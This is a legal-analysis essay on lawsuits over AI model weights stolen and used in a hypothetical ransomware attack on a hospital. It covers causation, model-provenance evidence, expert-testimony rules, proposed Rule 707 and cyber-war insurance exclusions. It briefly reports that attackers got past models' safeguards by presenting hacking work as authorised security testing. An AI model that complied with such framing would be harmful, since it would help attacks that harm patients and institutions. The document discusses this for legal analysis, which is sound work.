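Courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about drugs and poisons, where they separate general causation from specific causation. General causation means that a substance can cause the claimant's kind of disease, and specific causation means that it caused this claimant's disease. For a stolen model, general causation would mean that the model makes attacks on hospitals like this one more likely to succeed than the available alternatives do. Specific causation would mean that this attack would have failed without the model.

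The medical evidence needs the same two steps. In September 2020, ransomware forced the university hospital in Düsseldorf to turn away emergencies. An ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to another city instead, which delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. Prosecutors opened a homicide inquiry but dropped it because they couldn't show that earlier treatment would have saved her. A civil claimant faces a lower standard of proof, and the patient in the invented case needed treatment within the hour, but a doctor will still have to explain how the delay affected the outcome.

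The public evidence about AI attacks is of little help in judging but-for causation. After Anthropic's report, Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, wrote that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up and which "could have been done with standard tooling", according to CyberScoop. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. A criminal gang may not have ten skilled hackers to spare, but an intelligence service does, so it could have done the work without AI.

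### The doubling rule

Suppose experts build a replica of the hospital's network as it was on the day of the attack and have different models try to break in. The best freely available model succeeds in 8 of 100 attempts, and the stolen one in 12. If the stolen model succeeds wherever the free one would have, 8 of its 12 successes would have happened without the theft. The other 4 depended on the theft, so the probability that any one successful attack did is 4 in 12, or a third.

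In general:

probability of causation = (stolen rate − lawful rate) ÷ stolen rate = 1 − 1/RR

The relative risk (RR) is the success rate with the stolen model divided by the success rate with the best lawful alternative. The probability that the stolen model caused a particular harm exceeds one half only when RR is greater than 2.

| Stolen model's successes in 100 | RR | Probability of causation | Result on a preponderance |
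|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 | 33% | Claim fails |
| 16 | 2 | 50% | Claim fails |
| 20 | 2.5 | 60% | Claim succeeds |
| 24 | 3 | 67% | Claim succeeds |

The federal appeals court in California applied this reasoning in 1995, after the U.S. Supreme Court sent back the *Daubert* case about the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. It held that the families' statistical evidence had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach to the same drug in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), but declined to make a doubled risk a rigid test.

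### Objections to the rule

The formula assumes that every attack the free model could carry out would also work with the stolen one. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long criticised courts for making the equivalent assumption about diseases. The two models may be good at different things. If the free model could have entered only 4 of the 12 networks that the stolen model entered, the other 8 attacks depended on the theft, and the probability of causation is two thirds rather than one third. The formula therefore gives a minimum probability, provided the success rates are reliable. The experts could check the overlap by giving both models the same hundred tasks.

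The patient's claim is weaker if the attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose the stolen model succeeds in 24 percent of attempts and the free one in 8 percent. For a single attempt, the probability of causation is 67 percent, and the claim comfortably passes the doubling rule. If the attacker can make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.76²⁰, or 99.6 percent, with the stolen model and 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81 percent, with the free one. The probability of causation then falls to about 19 percent.

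Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail every time and a hospital may notice the first failure. Even so, the two sides would dispute whether to count single attempts or whole campaigns.

The patient's claim could still succeed, though, because the injury happened as a result of the hospital being closed during one particular hour. If a weaker, free model would have needed another week to get in, the hospital would have been open that day and would have treated the patient. The patient's claim therefore depends on whether a free model would have shut the hospital at that time, not whether it would have got in eventually. The delay wouldn't help the hospital's own claim for the cost of restoring its computers in the same way, since it would have had to pay that cost a week later anyway.

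The defendant will also dispute the comparison with lawful alternatives, because someone who attacks hospitals may not care whether a model is lawful. In both the Claude campaign and the Taiwan attack, the hackers got round a model's safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security testing. If the attacker would otherwise have tricked a leading commercial model in the same way, the right comparison is that model's success rate, which may be much higher than 8 percent. A state might also have used its own hackers instead of the stolen model.

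The experts will also need many runs. If the stolen model succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts and the free one in 8 of 100, the estimated RR is 2.5, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 5.4. With 1,000 attempts each and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 2.0 to 3.2.

An average is also weak evidence about a single attack, which was the problem for the Massachusetts driver forced off the road by an unidentified bus. The agent's commands may provide evidence specific to the attack. If they show the agent using a flaw that the free models never found in a thousand attempts, that is good evidence of but-for causation, whatever the average rates are. It would also help prove which model the attacker used, because the alternatives couldn't have done it.

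### How long a stolen model stays ahead

All these comparisons depend on the date of the attack, because freely downloadable models keep improving. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models vary:

- Just Security's average for Chinese models, some of them downloadable, was about seven months.
- Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that downloadable models lagged by about three months on average.
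- Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text and who came up with its ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 got both right for 91 percent of documents. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, managed 63 percent, only slightly better than the 59 percent of GPT-5.2, a closed model from 2025.

The last result suggests that the gap on a particular task can be much wider than the average gap. None of the three results shows how well models hack into hospitals, and a court would need a comparison on that task.

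In the invented case, suppose that the stolen model was four months ahead of anything on sale and that downloadable models trail the models on sale by seven months. Downloadable models would then match the stolen model eleven months after the theft. The attack came in the fourteenth month, so the patient would probably lose on but-for causation unless the thief had since improved the copy or the argument about timing succeeded.

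The doubling rule makes the period even shorter, because the claim fails once the free model reaches half the stolen model's success rate. Suppose that on the day of the theft the stolen model succeeds 24 percent of the time and the best free model 8 percent, and that the best free model gains two percentage points a month. It would take eight months to catch up, but only two to reach 12 percent. From then on, a claimant relying on the rates alone would lose, even though the stolen model was still much better.

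A claimant should therefore preserve a replica of the attacked network and copies of the models that could be downloaded at the time of the attack. Testing the models available at the time of the trial instead would compare the stolen model with alternatives the attacker never had.

### Ways round but-for causation

Courts have relaxed the but-for test in several kinds of cases where it seemed unfair. The oldest exception covers harm with two causes, each of which would have been enough to produce it. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with another fire before it burned the claimant's property. Under the but-for test, the railway could have escaped liability by arguing that the other fire would have done the same damage. Minnesota's highest court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a substantial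 factor in the damage.

This would help the patient only if the attacker ran two models side by side and each broke in on its own. A downloadable model that the attacker never ran doesn't count as a second cause. California juries hear the words "substantial factor" in ordinary negligence cases, but the standard instruction adds that conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

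Alternative liability deals with uncertainty about which wrongdoer caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward the claimant, and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so the California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the other had fired the shot. The patient might use this rule if thieves had taken weights from two careless developers and the experts couldn't tell which model had attacked the hospital. The rule wouldn't apply if one of the developers had lawfully published its model, because every possible defendant must have done something wrong.

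Market-share liability extends the idea to a whole industry. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women developed cancer because their mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had sold it, and the women couldn't identify the ones that had supplied their mothers. The California Supreme Court allowed them to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the DES that the woman's mother took.

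*Sindell* depended on the companies selling the same drug. Copies of one stolen model are the same product, unlike models from different developers. If ten companies were selling access to identical copies, a patient might be able to prove that the stolen model was responsible but not whose servers had run it. The patient would then have a reasonable argument for dividing the damages among the companies in proportion to their sales. But many states have rejected market-share liability even for DES, and the patient would still have to find the sales figures and bring enough of the companies before an American court.

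The doctrine of lost chance comes closer than alternative liability or market-share liability to answering the objection that a free model would have done the same damage. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 percent. Because the patient would probably have died anyway, the family couldn't satisfy the but-for test, but Washington's highest court let the claim proceed.

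The damages depend heavily on how a court defines the lost chance. Suppose the patient's injuries are worth $3 million and the theft raised the chance of a successful attack from 8 to 12 percent. Massachusetts multiplies the full damages by the fall in the claimant's chance of avoiding the harm, so a fall of four percentage points would give $120,000. Multiplying instead by the probability that the theft caused the injuries, which is one third (4 of the 12 percentage points), would give $1 million. The patient may get neither amount, because American courts have mostly confined the doctrine to medical negligence, and in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to apply it to a late cancer diagnosis.

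## Passing the Rule 702 test for expert testimony

A case that covers all five links needs at least three experts: a threat-intelligence analyst to testify about who took the weights, a scientist to compare the models, and someone to explain what would have happened to the hospital without the theft. In federal court, each can give an opinion only if the judge finds that the opinion satisfies Rule 702.

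### What the judge has to find

The witness must first be an expert by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". Under the current text, which Schwinger (2024) quotes in *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test*, the side calling the witness must then show that it is more likely than not that:

1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury (or the judge, if there is no jury) understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
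2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods; and
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

Rule 702 has included the words "more likely than not" since December 2023. The Supreme Court had endorsed that standard for such preliminary questions in 1987, but many courts were leaving the rule's requirements to the jury as questions of how much weight the testimony deserved, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules. If an analyst examined only one of the four servers the thieves used, a judge might once have let the jury decide how much that mattered, but now the judge must first decide whether one server was enough.

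The amendment also tightened the fourth requirement, so that an opinion can't go further than the method supports. The drafters' note applies this to "feature comparison" evidence, in which an expert reports that two items share certain features. Model fingerprints are this kind of evidence. A scientist whose test shows that two models have a common ancestor can tell the jury so, but can't add that the company stole the weights.

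Courts may still differ in how strictly they apply the amendment. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp* (2026), in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged it to enforce the new wording.

Rule 702 concerns how an expert reached an opinion. An analyst who names the right country on a hunch should not testify, but two experts with sound methods can both testify even if they contradict each other and at least one must be wrong. If the plaintiff's only expert on causation can't testify, the judge will probably end the lawsuit before trial.

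The rule matters less in a suit against the state itself, because federal law provides for a judge to try such cases without a jury, and judges tend to be more willing to hear doubtful experts when they decide the facts themselves. U.S. state courts have their own rules. Illinois, where Mondelez sued its insurer, still uses an older test for new scientific methods, based only on whether the relevant field generally accepts them. A model-comparison method that a few research teams invented last year could easily fail that test.

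### Three Supreme Court cases

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) gave federal judges five factors to consider: whether the method is testable and has been tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field accepts it. Judges can give some factors more weight than others, and an expert doesn't need to satisfy them all.

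*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) deals with experts whose data don't support their conclusions. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which baby mice developed a different cancer after researchers injected them with huge doses. They also cited studies of workers, but the researchers who ran those studies had not been willing to blame PCBs. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too great, and that appeals courts should usually defer to the trial judge.

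In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a tyre had burst and caused a fatal crash. An engineer relying on experience examined the tyre by sight and touch and blamed a manufacturing defect. The engineer reasoned that a defect was the cause unless the tyre showed at least two of four signs of misuse. This tyre was badly worn and showed some of the signs, but the engineer judged them too slight to count. The Court accepted that people can learn a great deal about tyres from experience. But it held that *Daubert* also applies to experts who rely on experience, and that they must be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work.

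Under that last requirement, an intelligence analyst who would write "moderate confidence" in a report for a paying client can't tell a jury that the state was certainly responsible.

### The threat-intelligence analyst

The analyst usually has years of experience and can document each step of the reasoning, but has no measured error rate. Experience alone can be enough under Rule 702. According to the drafters' note of 2000, a witness who relies on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis for it.

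The most useful ruling on attribution methods so far comes from the bitcoin case against Roman Sterlingov. Prosecutors accused him of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that hid where customers' bitcoins came from, and of laundering $400 million through it, according to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024). Their experts used Chainalysis's program Reactor, which groups bitcoin addresses that seem to belong to one owner, much as Marczak grouped the Pegasus servers. If a single payment draws on several addresses, the same person probably controls them all. Reactor also looks for patterns in how a service builds its transactions.

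Sterlingov's lawyers objected that nobody had reported how often Reactor, Chainalysis's program, wrongly linked two addresses. Chainalysis had kept no record of the program's errors. Schwinger recounts that the judge still found that Reactor "easily clears the threshold for reliability". FBI agents had made test payments to Bitcoin Fog and traced five of its addresses by hand, and Reactor had found four of the five. A rival company's software gave similar results, and the defence's own expert called the main technique "highly reliable" and reproduced much of the analysis. A jury convicted Sterlingov shortly afterwards.

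The judge had good reasons to admit the testimony, but the evidence about errors was weak. Reactor found four of five known addresses, which shows how many it misses. The defence's objection was about how many innocent people's addresses it adds, and the result gives almost no evidence of that. One prosecution expert had never heard of a false match, but that may be because nobody is counting them. The drafters' note of 2023 encourages judges to get an estimate of the error rate where possible, so another judge might be stricter. Sterlingov's appeal may not resolve the question. Index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog appeal tests DOJ theory* reports that the hearing was mainly about whether Bitcoin Fog had operated in Washington.

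The expert's own experience can matter as much as the method. In *United States v. Crater* (2024), the federal appeals court in Boston let a cryptocurrency investigator with no computer science degree testify because she had trained Interpol and several US government departments in the subject. In *SEC v. Terraform Labs* (2023), a federal judge in New York excluded an expert who couldn't name any tool he had used professionally to trace cryptocurrency transactions. A court might exclude a retired general's testimony about Chinese hacking for the same reason if he had never traced an intrusion himself.

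These rulings are of limited help to an analyst who attributes a weight theft to a state, because bitcoin tracing is easier to test. Bitcoin transactions are public, so the other side's expert can repeat the work, and investigators can send a payment themselves to create a test case with a known answer. A developer can't create such a test case for a theft by a foreign intelligence service. Marczak's scans in the Saudi spyware case were closer to the bitcoin evidence, because another researcher could have repeated them at the time.

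### The expert in the BuzzFeed case

*Gubarev v. BuzzFeed* shows how lawyers would attack this kind of testimony. In January 2017, BuzzFeed published a dossier on Donald Trump alleging that the web-hosting company XBT and its affiliates had helped hack the Democratic Party's leaders. XBT and its founder, Aleksej Gubarev, sued for defamation. BuzzFeed hired Anthony Ferrante, a former chief of staff of the FBI's cyber division, to look for evidence that the allegation was true.

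John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, had his emails stolen after he clicked a link to a fake Google page. Ferrante found three nearly identical fake pages, one at an internet address belonging to an XBT subsidiary, as Hall (2019) reported in *Expert in Trump dossier trial says tech firm's services were used*. From this and other evidence, Ferrante concluded that Russian spies had apparently used XBT's equipment in the campaign against the Democrats.

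Cole (2018), in *Expert report of Dr. Eric Cole*, attacked these findings on XBT's behalf. Cole's best point was that Ferrante conceded in his own report that his firm "could not establish a technical connection" between XBT and the address used to create the link Podesta clicked. Cole also pointed out that criminals can rent or hack a hosting company's machines without its knowledge, and that XBT's addresses were a tiny fraction of the thousands listed in an NSA report Ferrante cited.

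Some of Cole's other objections were poor. He complained that Ferrante wrote "suggests" nine times and never "proof", but an expert who uses cautious words for uncertain findings is doing what Rule 702 requires. He also wrote that internet addresses are easy to forge, which is true of some traffic, but a fake login page needs a real address or the victim's browser can't load it.

*Joiner* allows a judge to exclude expert testimony with a gap like the one in Ferrante's evidence. The pages supported the opinion that spies had used XBT's machines, but not that XBT had knowingly helped, and Ferrante did not offer that second opinion. The judge ended the case in December 2018, so no jury heard either expert. The ruling rested on the law's protection of fair reports of official proceedings, which made it unnecessary to decide whether the dossier was accurate.

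An analyst in the hypothetical case would face the same objection at each step. A shared server may link the theft to a known group, but the analyst needs separate evidence that the group works for a government and that the government ordered this theft.

### The provenance scientist

The scientist who compares the models can answer questions about error rates much better. A mathematical proof supports the test that compares the positions of hidden units, and anyone with both sets of weights can repeat the test. The proof applies to models of any size, but researchers tried the test mostly on models with about seven billion weights. A frontier model may have hundreds of times as many. The scientist would have to inspect the developer's training code to confirm that the proof's conditions hold, and would also have to show that the software works properly on much larger files.

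A defence lawyer will object that nobody has tried the test against a state determined to disguise its copy. That is no reason to exclude a match found in the weights, because disguising a copy can make the test miss it but cannot create a false match. The objection would have force against a company whose expert offered the test's failure to find a match as proof of innocence.

Tests that use only a model's answers can be more vulnerable to challenge. The paper that introduced Stemma, the test based on shared mistakes, warns against using it as the sole basis for naming a source. An expert who relied on it alone would be much like Joiner's experts, who drew a conclusion that the researchers they cited had declined to draw.

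The judge could also exclude a good result if the scientist overstates it. The judge should not let the scientist tell the jury that a p-value of one in a billion is the chance that the company is innocent, because that claim goes well beyond what the method can show.

The closest precedent is probably software that estimates how much more likely a mixture of several people's DNA would be if the suspect had contributed to it. In March 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the use of such software in *United States v. Anderson*, according to Reed Smith's *Third Circuit Upholds Rule 702 Admissibility of Probabilistic Genotype Evidence*. So judges will admit a complicated statistical program that jurors can't check themselves. But DNA laboratories could cite years of validation studies, while model comparison has only a handful of papers.

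### The witness on causation

The causation expert has the hardest job, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the theft. Judges allow experts to estimate what would have happened in other kinds of cases. In price-fixing cases, for example, economists regularly testify about what people would have paid if companies had not fixed prices. The expert must still show that the estimate depends more on evidence than on the expert's own choices.

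Those choices could easily decide the case here. Suppose again that the stolen model breaks into the replica of the hospital's network in 24 of 100 attempts and the best free model in 8, which makes the probability of causation 67 percent. If the defendant's expert gives the free model better software tools and more time, and it succeeds 13 times in 100, the probability falls to 1 − 13/24, or 46 percent, and a claim that relied on these rates alone would fail. The patient's expert should therefore put as much effort into the free model as into the stolen one, and record the budget, tools and number of attempts allowed to each before testing starts.

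The judge will also notice that the expert ran the experiment for the lawsuit. In 1995, when *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court treated research done independently of litigation as more trustworthy. Independent research comparing these two models on a copy of this hospital's network is unlikely to exist, so the expert needs some outside check, such as letting the defence repeat the experiment.

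The expert must also account for obvious alternative explanations, including that the attackers tricked a commercial model into helping or relied on a team of human hackers. An expert who compared the stolen model with only one free model could reasonably testify that the stolen model performed better, but those data wouldn't support an opinion that the attack was impossible without the theft.

### When courts trusted a method too soon

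American courts have admitted many comparison methods before anyone measured how often they were wrong. For about forty years, the FBI measured trace metals in lead bullets, and examiners testified that a bullet from a crime scene matched those in a suspect's box. The measurements were accurate, but nobody knew how many other boxes contained lead with the same composition. The FBI abandoned the method in 2005, a year after a National Research Council report criticised the conclusions examiners drew from it.

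The correlation that led to the accusation against Huawei's Pangu has the same weakness, because nobody had measured how often models from independent developers correlate that strongly.

In 2009 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed forensic methods in *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. They found that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. In 2015 the FBI admitted that its hair examiners had made erroneous statements in over 90 percent of the trial transcripts it had reviewed so far.

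In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientists advising President Obama, went further and called for evidence of accuracy from studies in which examiners judge samples whose true source the organisers know. It said that practitioners' long experience and confidence could not replace such studies. Bite-mark comparison fell far short of this standard. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as valid but concluded that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another, which is far more often than most jurors would expect. It approved DNA-mixture software only for the kinds of mixture on which researchers had properly tested it.

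Some judges became stricter. In 2016 Judge Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, excluded a handwriting expert in *Almeciga v. Center for Investigative Reporting*, a case in which a woman claimed that somebody had forged her signature on a release. But the Justice Department rejected PCAST's main recommendations, and most courts kept admitting fingerprint and firearms evidence, sometimes with limits on what the examiner could claim. A judge who has admitted a method for decades is reluctant to declare it unreliable, because that would cast doubt on old convictions. Model comparison has no such history, so judges are free to demand proper studies from the start.

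### What validation would take

After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI computer searched for matches to a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. One of the closest belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An examiner declared it a match, two colleagues who knew of that conclusion agreed, and the FBI held Mayfield for two weeks. The print belonged to an Algerian man. A developer that tests hundreds of services and investigates the one that looks most like its own model could make the same mistake.

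Blind tests would reduce that danger. An independent laboratory could prepare a collection of copied, distilled and unrelated models, including copies that another team had tried to disguise, and ask experts to classify them. In an actual case, a second expert could examine the suspect model alongside several unrelated ones without knowing which was the suspect.

The laboratory should publish every false match and the number of unrelated pairs it tested, because even a perfect score means little if that number is small. If a test makes no false matches in n independent trials, its false-match rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate below one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 independent pairs with no false matches. Researchers tried the hidden-unit tests on 141 unrelated pairs. If those pairs were independent, a perfect score would show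 only that the rate is below about 2 percent. They provide less information than that because they reused the same 21 models.

The models should be about as large as the one in dispute, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Few companies train frontier models, so 3,000 independent pairs of them don't exist. For the largest models, experts will have to combine a mathematical guarantee with tests on smaller models and on whatever checkpoints developers will lend.

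Experts also need to agree on the threshold and the reference models before anyone tests the suspect model. If the two sides can't agree, Rule 706 lets the judge appoint a neutral expert to do the comparison.

Attribution analysts could take blind tests too, since even a rough error rate would be better than none. Organisers could give them evidence from past intrusions that ended in a confession or conviction, with the names removed, or from exercises in which one team imitates another. The analysts might recognise a famous case, and solved cases are probably easier than unsolved ones, so the results would overstate their accuracy.

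### AI output without an expert

If an expert relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 requires the expert to show that the tool is reliable. The law is less clear when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin says no evidence rule directly forbids this, although judges have general powers to exclude misleading evidence.

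Furman's committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. The original version, reprinted in National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), applied the Rule 702 requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The committee published it in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

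Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that the term could cover GPS data and surveillance footage, and the American Bar Association called the whole rule redundant, as LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* reports. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that AI evidence was already reaching criminal trials without expert support.

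On 7 May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could replace the expert only in exceptional circumstances. The draft would also require advance notice to the other side. The committee decided against publishing it for another round of comments and planned to consult technical experts first. Furman reported this to the committee's parent body for its June meeting.

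The consultation was due on 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, partly because they can't agree on a definition of AI. Bloomberg Law's earlier *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for over three years. Courts will therefore have to apply the existing rules to any case brought soon.

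Rule 707 would seldom matter in a well-prepared lawsuit over stolen weights, because the three experts would testify in person. It would matter if the hospital's IT manager ran the attacker's ransom note through an AI classifier and told the jury that it had identified the stolen model with 94 percent confidence. The manager couldn't explain how the classifier worked, whether its makers had tested it on ransom notes, or how often it confused the stolen model with one distilled from the same developer's models. An insurer might also submit a printout from an automated attribution service. Under the draft rule, either kind of evidence would usually need an expert to support it.

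The draft wouldn't affect the attacking agent's commands if the patient offered them only to show what the agent did to the hospital's servers, because they aren't an expert opinion. The defendant might instead claim that someone used AI to fabricate the commands, and the committee has drafted a separate rule for such claims. The defendant would have to produce real evidence of fabrication, and the patient would then have to show that the commands were more likely than not genuine. The committee is in no hurry to adopt this rule. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a challenge to evidence as a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). A hospital that hashed its logs on the day of the attack should be able to answer most claims that someone forged them later.

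## What an insurer must prove to refuse a claim

Insurers have a stronger financial reason than almost anyone else to prove that a foreign state stole the weights. Many policies exclude war or state-backed hacking, so an insurer that proves this might avoid paying a large claim, while a victim who proves it may never collect any money from the state. The insurer normally has the burden of proving that an exclusion applies. Zurich had that burden when Mondelez sued it over NotPetya, and the judge kept the White House's accusation against Russia from the jury.

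### Merck v. ACE

NotPetya also infected more than 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, about 10,000 of them within ninety seconds. Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion and claimed under 26 property policies, which covered the corruption of data and software. The policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

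The insurers had plenty of evidence against Russia. *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a critique by Kennedys, a law firm that takes the insurers' side, lists a leaked CIA assessment, statements by the White House and its allies, and the indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers. The insurers' consultants, Kroll, concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia had "very likely" orchestrated the attack. That wording mixes confidence and likelihood, two scales that ODNI's analysts must keep apart. Merck replied that NotPetya was a form of ransomware, not an official act of a state.

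In December 2021 the trial judge ruled that the exclusion didn't cover NotPetya. Eight insurers, with $699 million still in dispute, appealed and lost in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). They had argued that "hostile" described anything a government did out of ill will. The court held that the exclusion required military action and didn't reach an attack on a company selling accounting software to civilian customers, whether or not a government was behind it. The insurers therefore couldn't have won just by proving that Russia was responsible, and no court decided whether it was.

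The judges relied on older cases about physical fighting. Courts had applied war exclusions to veterans' claims against a maker of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, and to a fire that destroyed a milk plant near Saigon after a military flare drifted onto it. Courts had refused to apply one to the loss of a Pan Am airliner that hijackers destroyed.

Kennedys objects that most of these cases are older than the internet, and that the exclusion doesn't mention bombs or rockets either. The insurers also had a good argument that the words "in time of peace" are hard to reconcile with a rule that the exclusion covers only something like war. The court also described the attack as wholly outside any armed conflict without deciding whether the Russian military had launched it against Ukraine, where Russia was already involved in a war. The better reason for the result is that American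 courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguities in the policyholder's favour. Insurers had known about state hacking for years but hadn't changed the old wording.

*State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) reports that the remaining insurers eventually settled and that an English court might well have decided the case differently.

The standard American liability policy has changed only slightly since then. ISO, which drafts forms that many US insurers use, added a sentence to its war exclusion, effective January 2026. The new text, reprinted in PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025), applies the exclusion "regardless of the means used", including cyber means. The insurer must still prove a war, an uprising or "warlike action by a military force", and a spy agency's quiet copying of a set of weights is probably none of these.

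### The London clauses

Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a market where many cyber insurers operate, has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. The policy must also give the insurer and the policyholder a "robust basis" for agreeing on who was responsible. Insurers may write their own clause, but many use clauses drafted by the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body. *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* (Rosanes, 2026) calls one of these, LMA5567, the most widely adopted wording.

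The association published its first four models in November 2021. They all use the phrase "cyber operation" for certain kinds of hacking by or on behalf of a state, but they exclude different amounts of it:

- **LMA5564** excludes every cyber operation.
- **LMA5565** excludes operations that form part of a war, retaliation between major powers, and operations that seriously harm a country's functioning or security. It caps what the insurer pays for any others.
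- **LMA5566** has the same exclusions as LMA5565 but no special caps.
- **LMA5567** also preserves cover for the policyholder's computers outside the seriously harmed country.

All four exclusions have the same rules on attribution, which appear in the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*. The "primary but not exclusive factor" in attribution is whether the government of the country containing the affected computer blames another state. Until that government decides, the insurer may rely on an "objectively reasonable" inference about who was responsible, and "during this period no loss shall be paid". If the government takes unreasonably long, stays silent or declares that it can't tell who was responsible, the insurer has to prove attribution with other available evidence.

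In January 2023 the Lloyd's Market Association replaced these rules. Its new "A" forms, such as *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (LMA5567A), state that the insurer's burden of proof is unchanged. They require both sides to consider the reasonable evidence available to them, which "may include" an official attribution. The "B" version of that exclusion omits attribution and doesn't mention the burden of proof, which ordinary law places on the insurer anyway.

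*War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), from the reinsurer Munich Re, requires both sides to consider an official attribution and lets the insurer draw a reasonable inference if there isn't one, but doesn't suspend payment.

| Wording | Role of an official attribution | Payment while waiting | Is copying a cyber operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 forms | Main factor | Suspended | No |
| 2023 "A" forms | One piece of evidence | No special rule | Yes |
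| 2023 "B" forms | Not mentioned | No special rule | Yes |
| Munich Re, 2023 | Both sides must consider it | No special rule | No |

### How a contract can change what counts as proof

The 2021 wording could have helped Zurich a great deal. Under LMA5567, the parties agree that whether the government has blamed another state is itself relevant. An insurer could therefore offer a statement like the White House's only to prove that officials made the accusation, and the hearsay rule wouldn't exclude it. The policyholder could still produce evidence that the accusation was wrong, because the government's view is not the "exclusive" factor, but the contract treats that view as the most important evidence.

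The "A" forms help an insurer less. They set out what the two sides should consider when assessing a claim, but don't give an official accusation any particular weight. An insurer in an American court may face the same hearsay objection as Zurich.

The suspension of payments in the 2021 forms could matter as much as the rule about evidence. The US government didn't publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until nearly eight months after the attack. A hospital with locked computers might not survive that long without insurance money, though a large drug company could. The clause is also badly drafted, because read literally it could stop payment on any suspicious attack as soon as it happens, even if the insurer has no evidence against a state. A court would probably let the insurer withhold money only if it had first reasonably inferred that a state was responsible. But an inference can be reasonable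 without being more likely than not, so an insurer might lawfully delay payment on evidence that would lose at trial.

Even with these clauses, a judge or arbitrator would have plenty left to decide:

- **Whether a government has made an attribution.** The 2021 forms count the views of intelligence services, so an insurer might rely on something like the leaked CIA assessment of NotPetya. The "A" forms refer to "formal or official attribution", which a leak is not.
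- **Which government matters.** If the thieves took the weights from a data centre in Ireland, the 2021 forms look to the Irish government, even if the developer is American and the FBI investigated.
- **Whether the accusation goes far enough.** The 2021 forms cover people acting on a state's behalf, while the 2023 forms require its direction or control. A hacker who steals weights hoping to sell them to a ministry meets neither test. A statement that a government was "likely" aware of a theft would also fall short.
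- **How long is too long.** The forms don't define an unreasonable delay.

The Lloyd's Market Association does not advise on whether any of its clauses will work. It warns that this depends on the governing law, how the parties resolve disputes and the facts. In March 2026, Simmons & Simmons still described the new cyber wordings as "largely untested".

### The developer's loss from the theft

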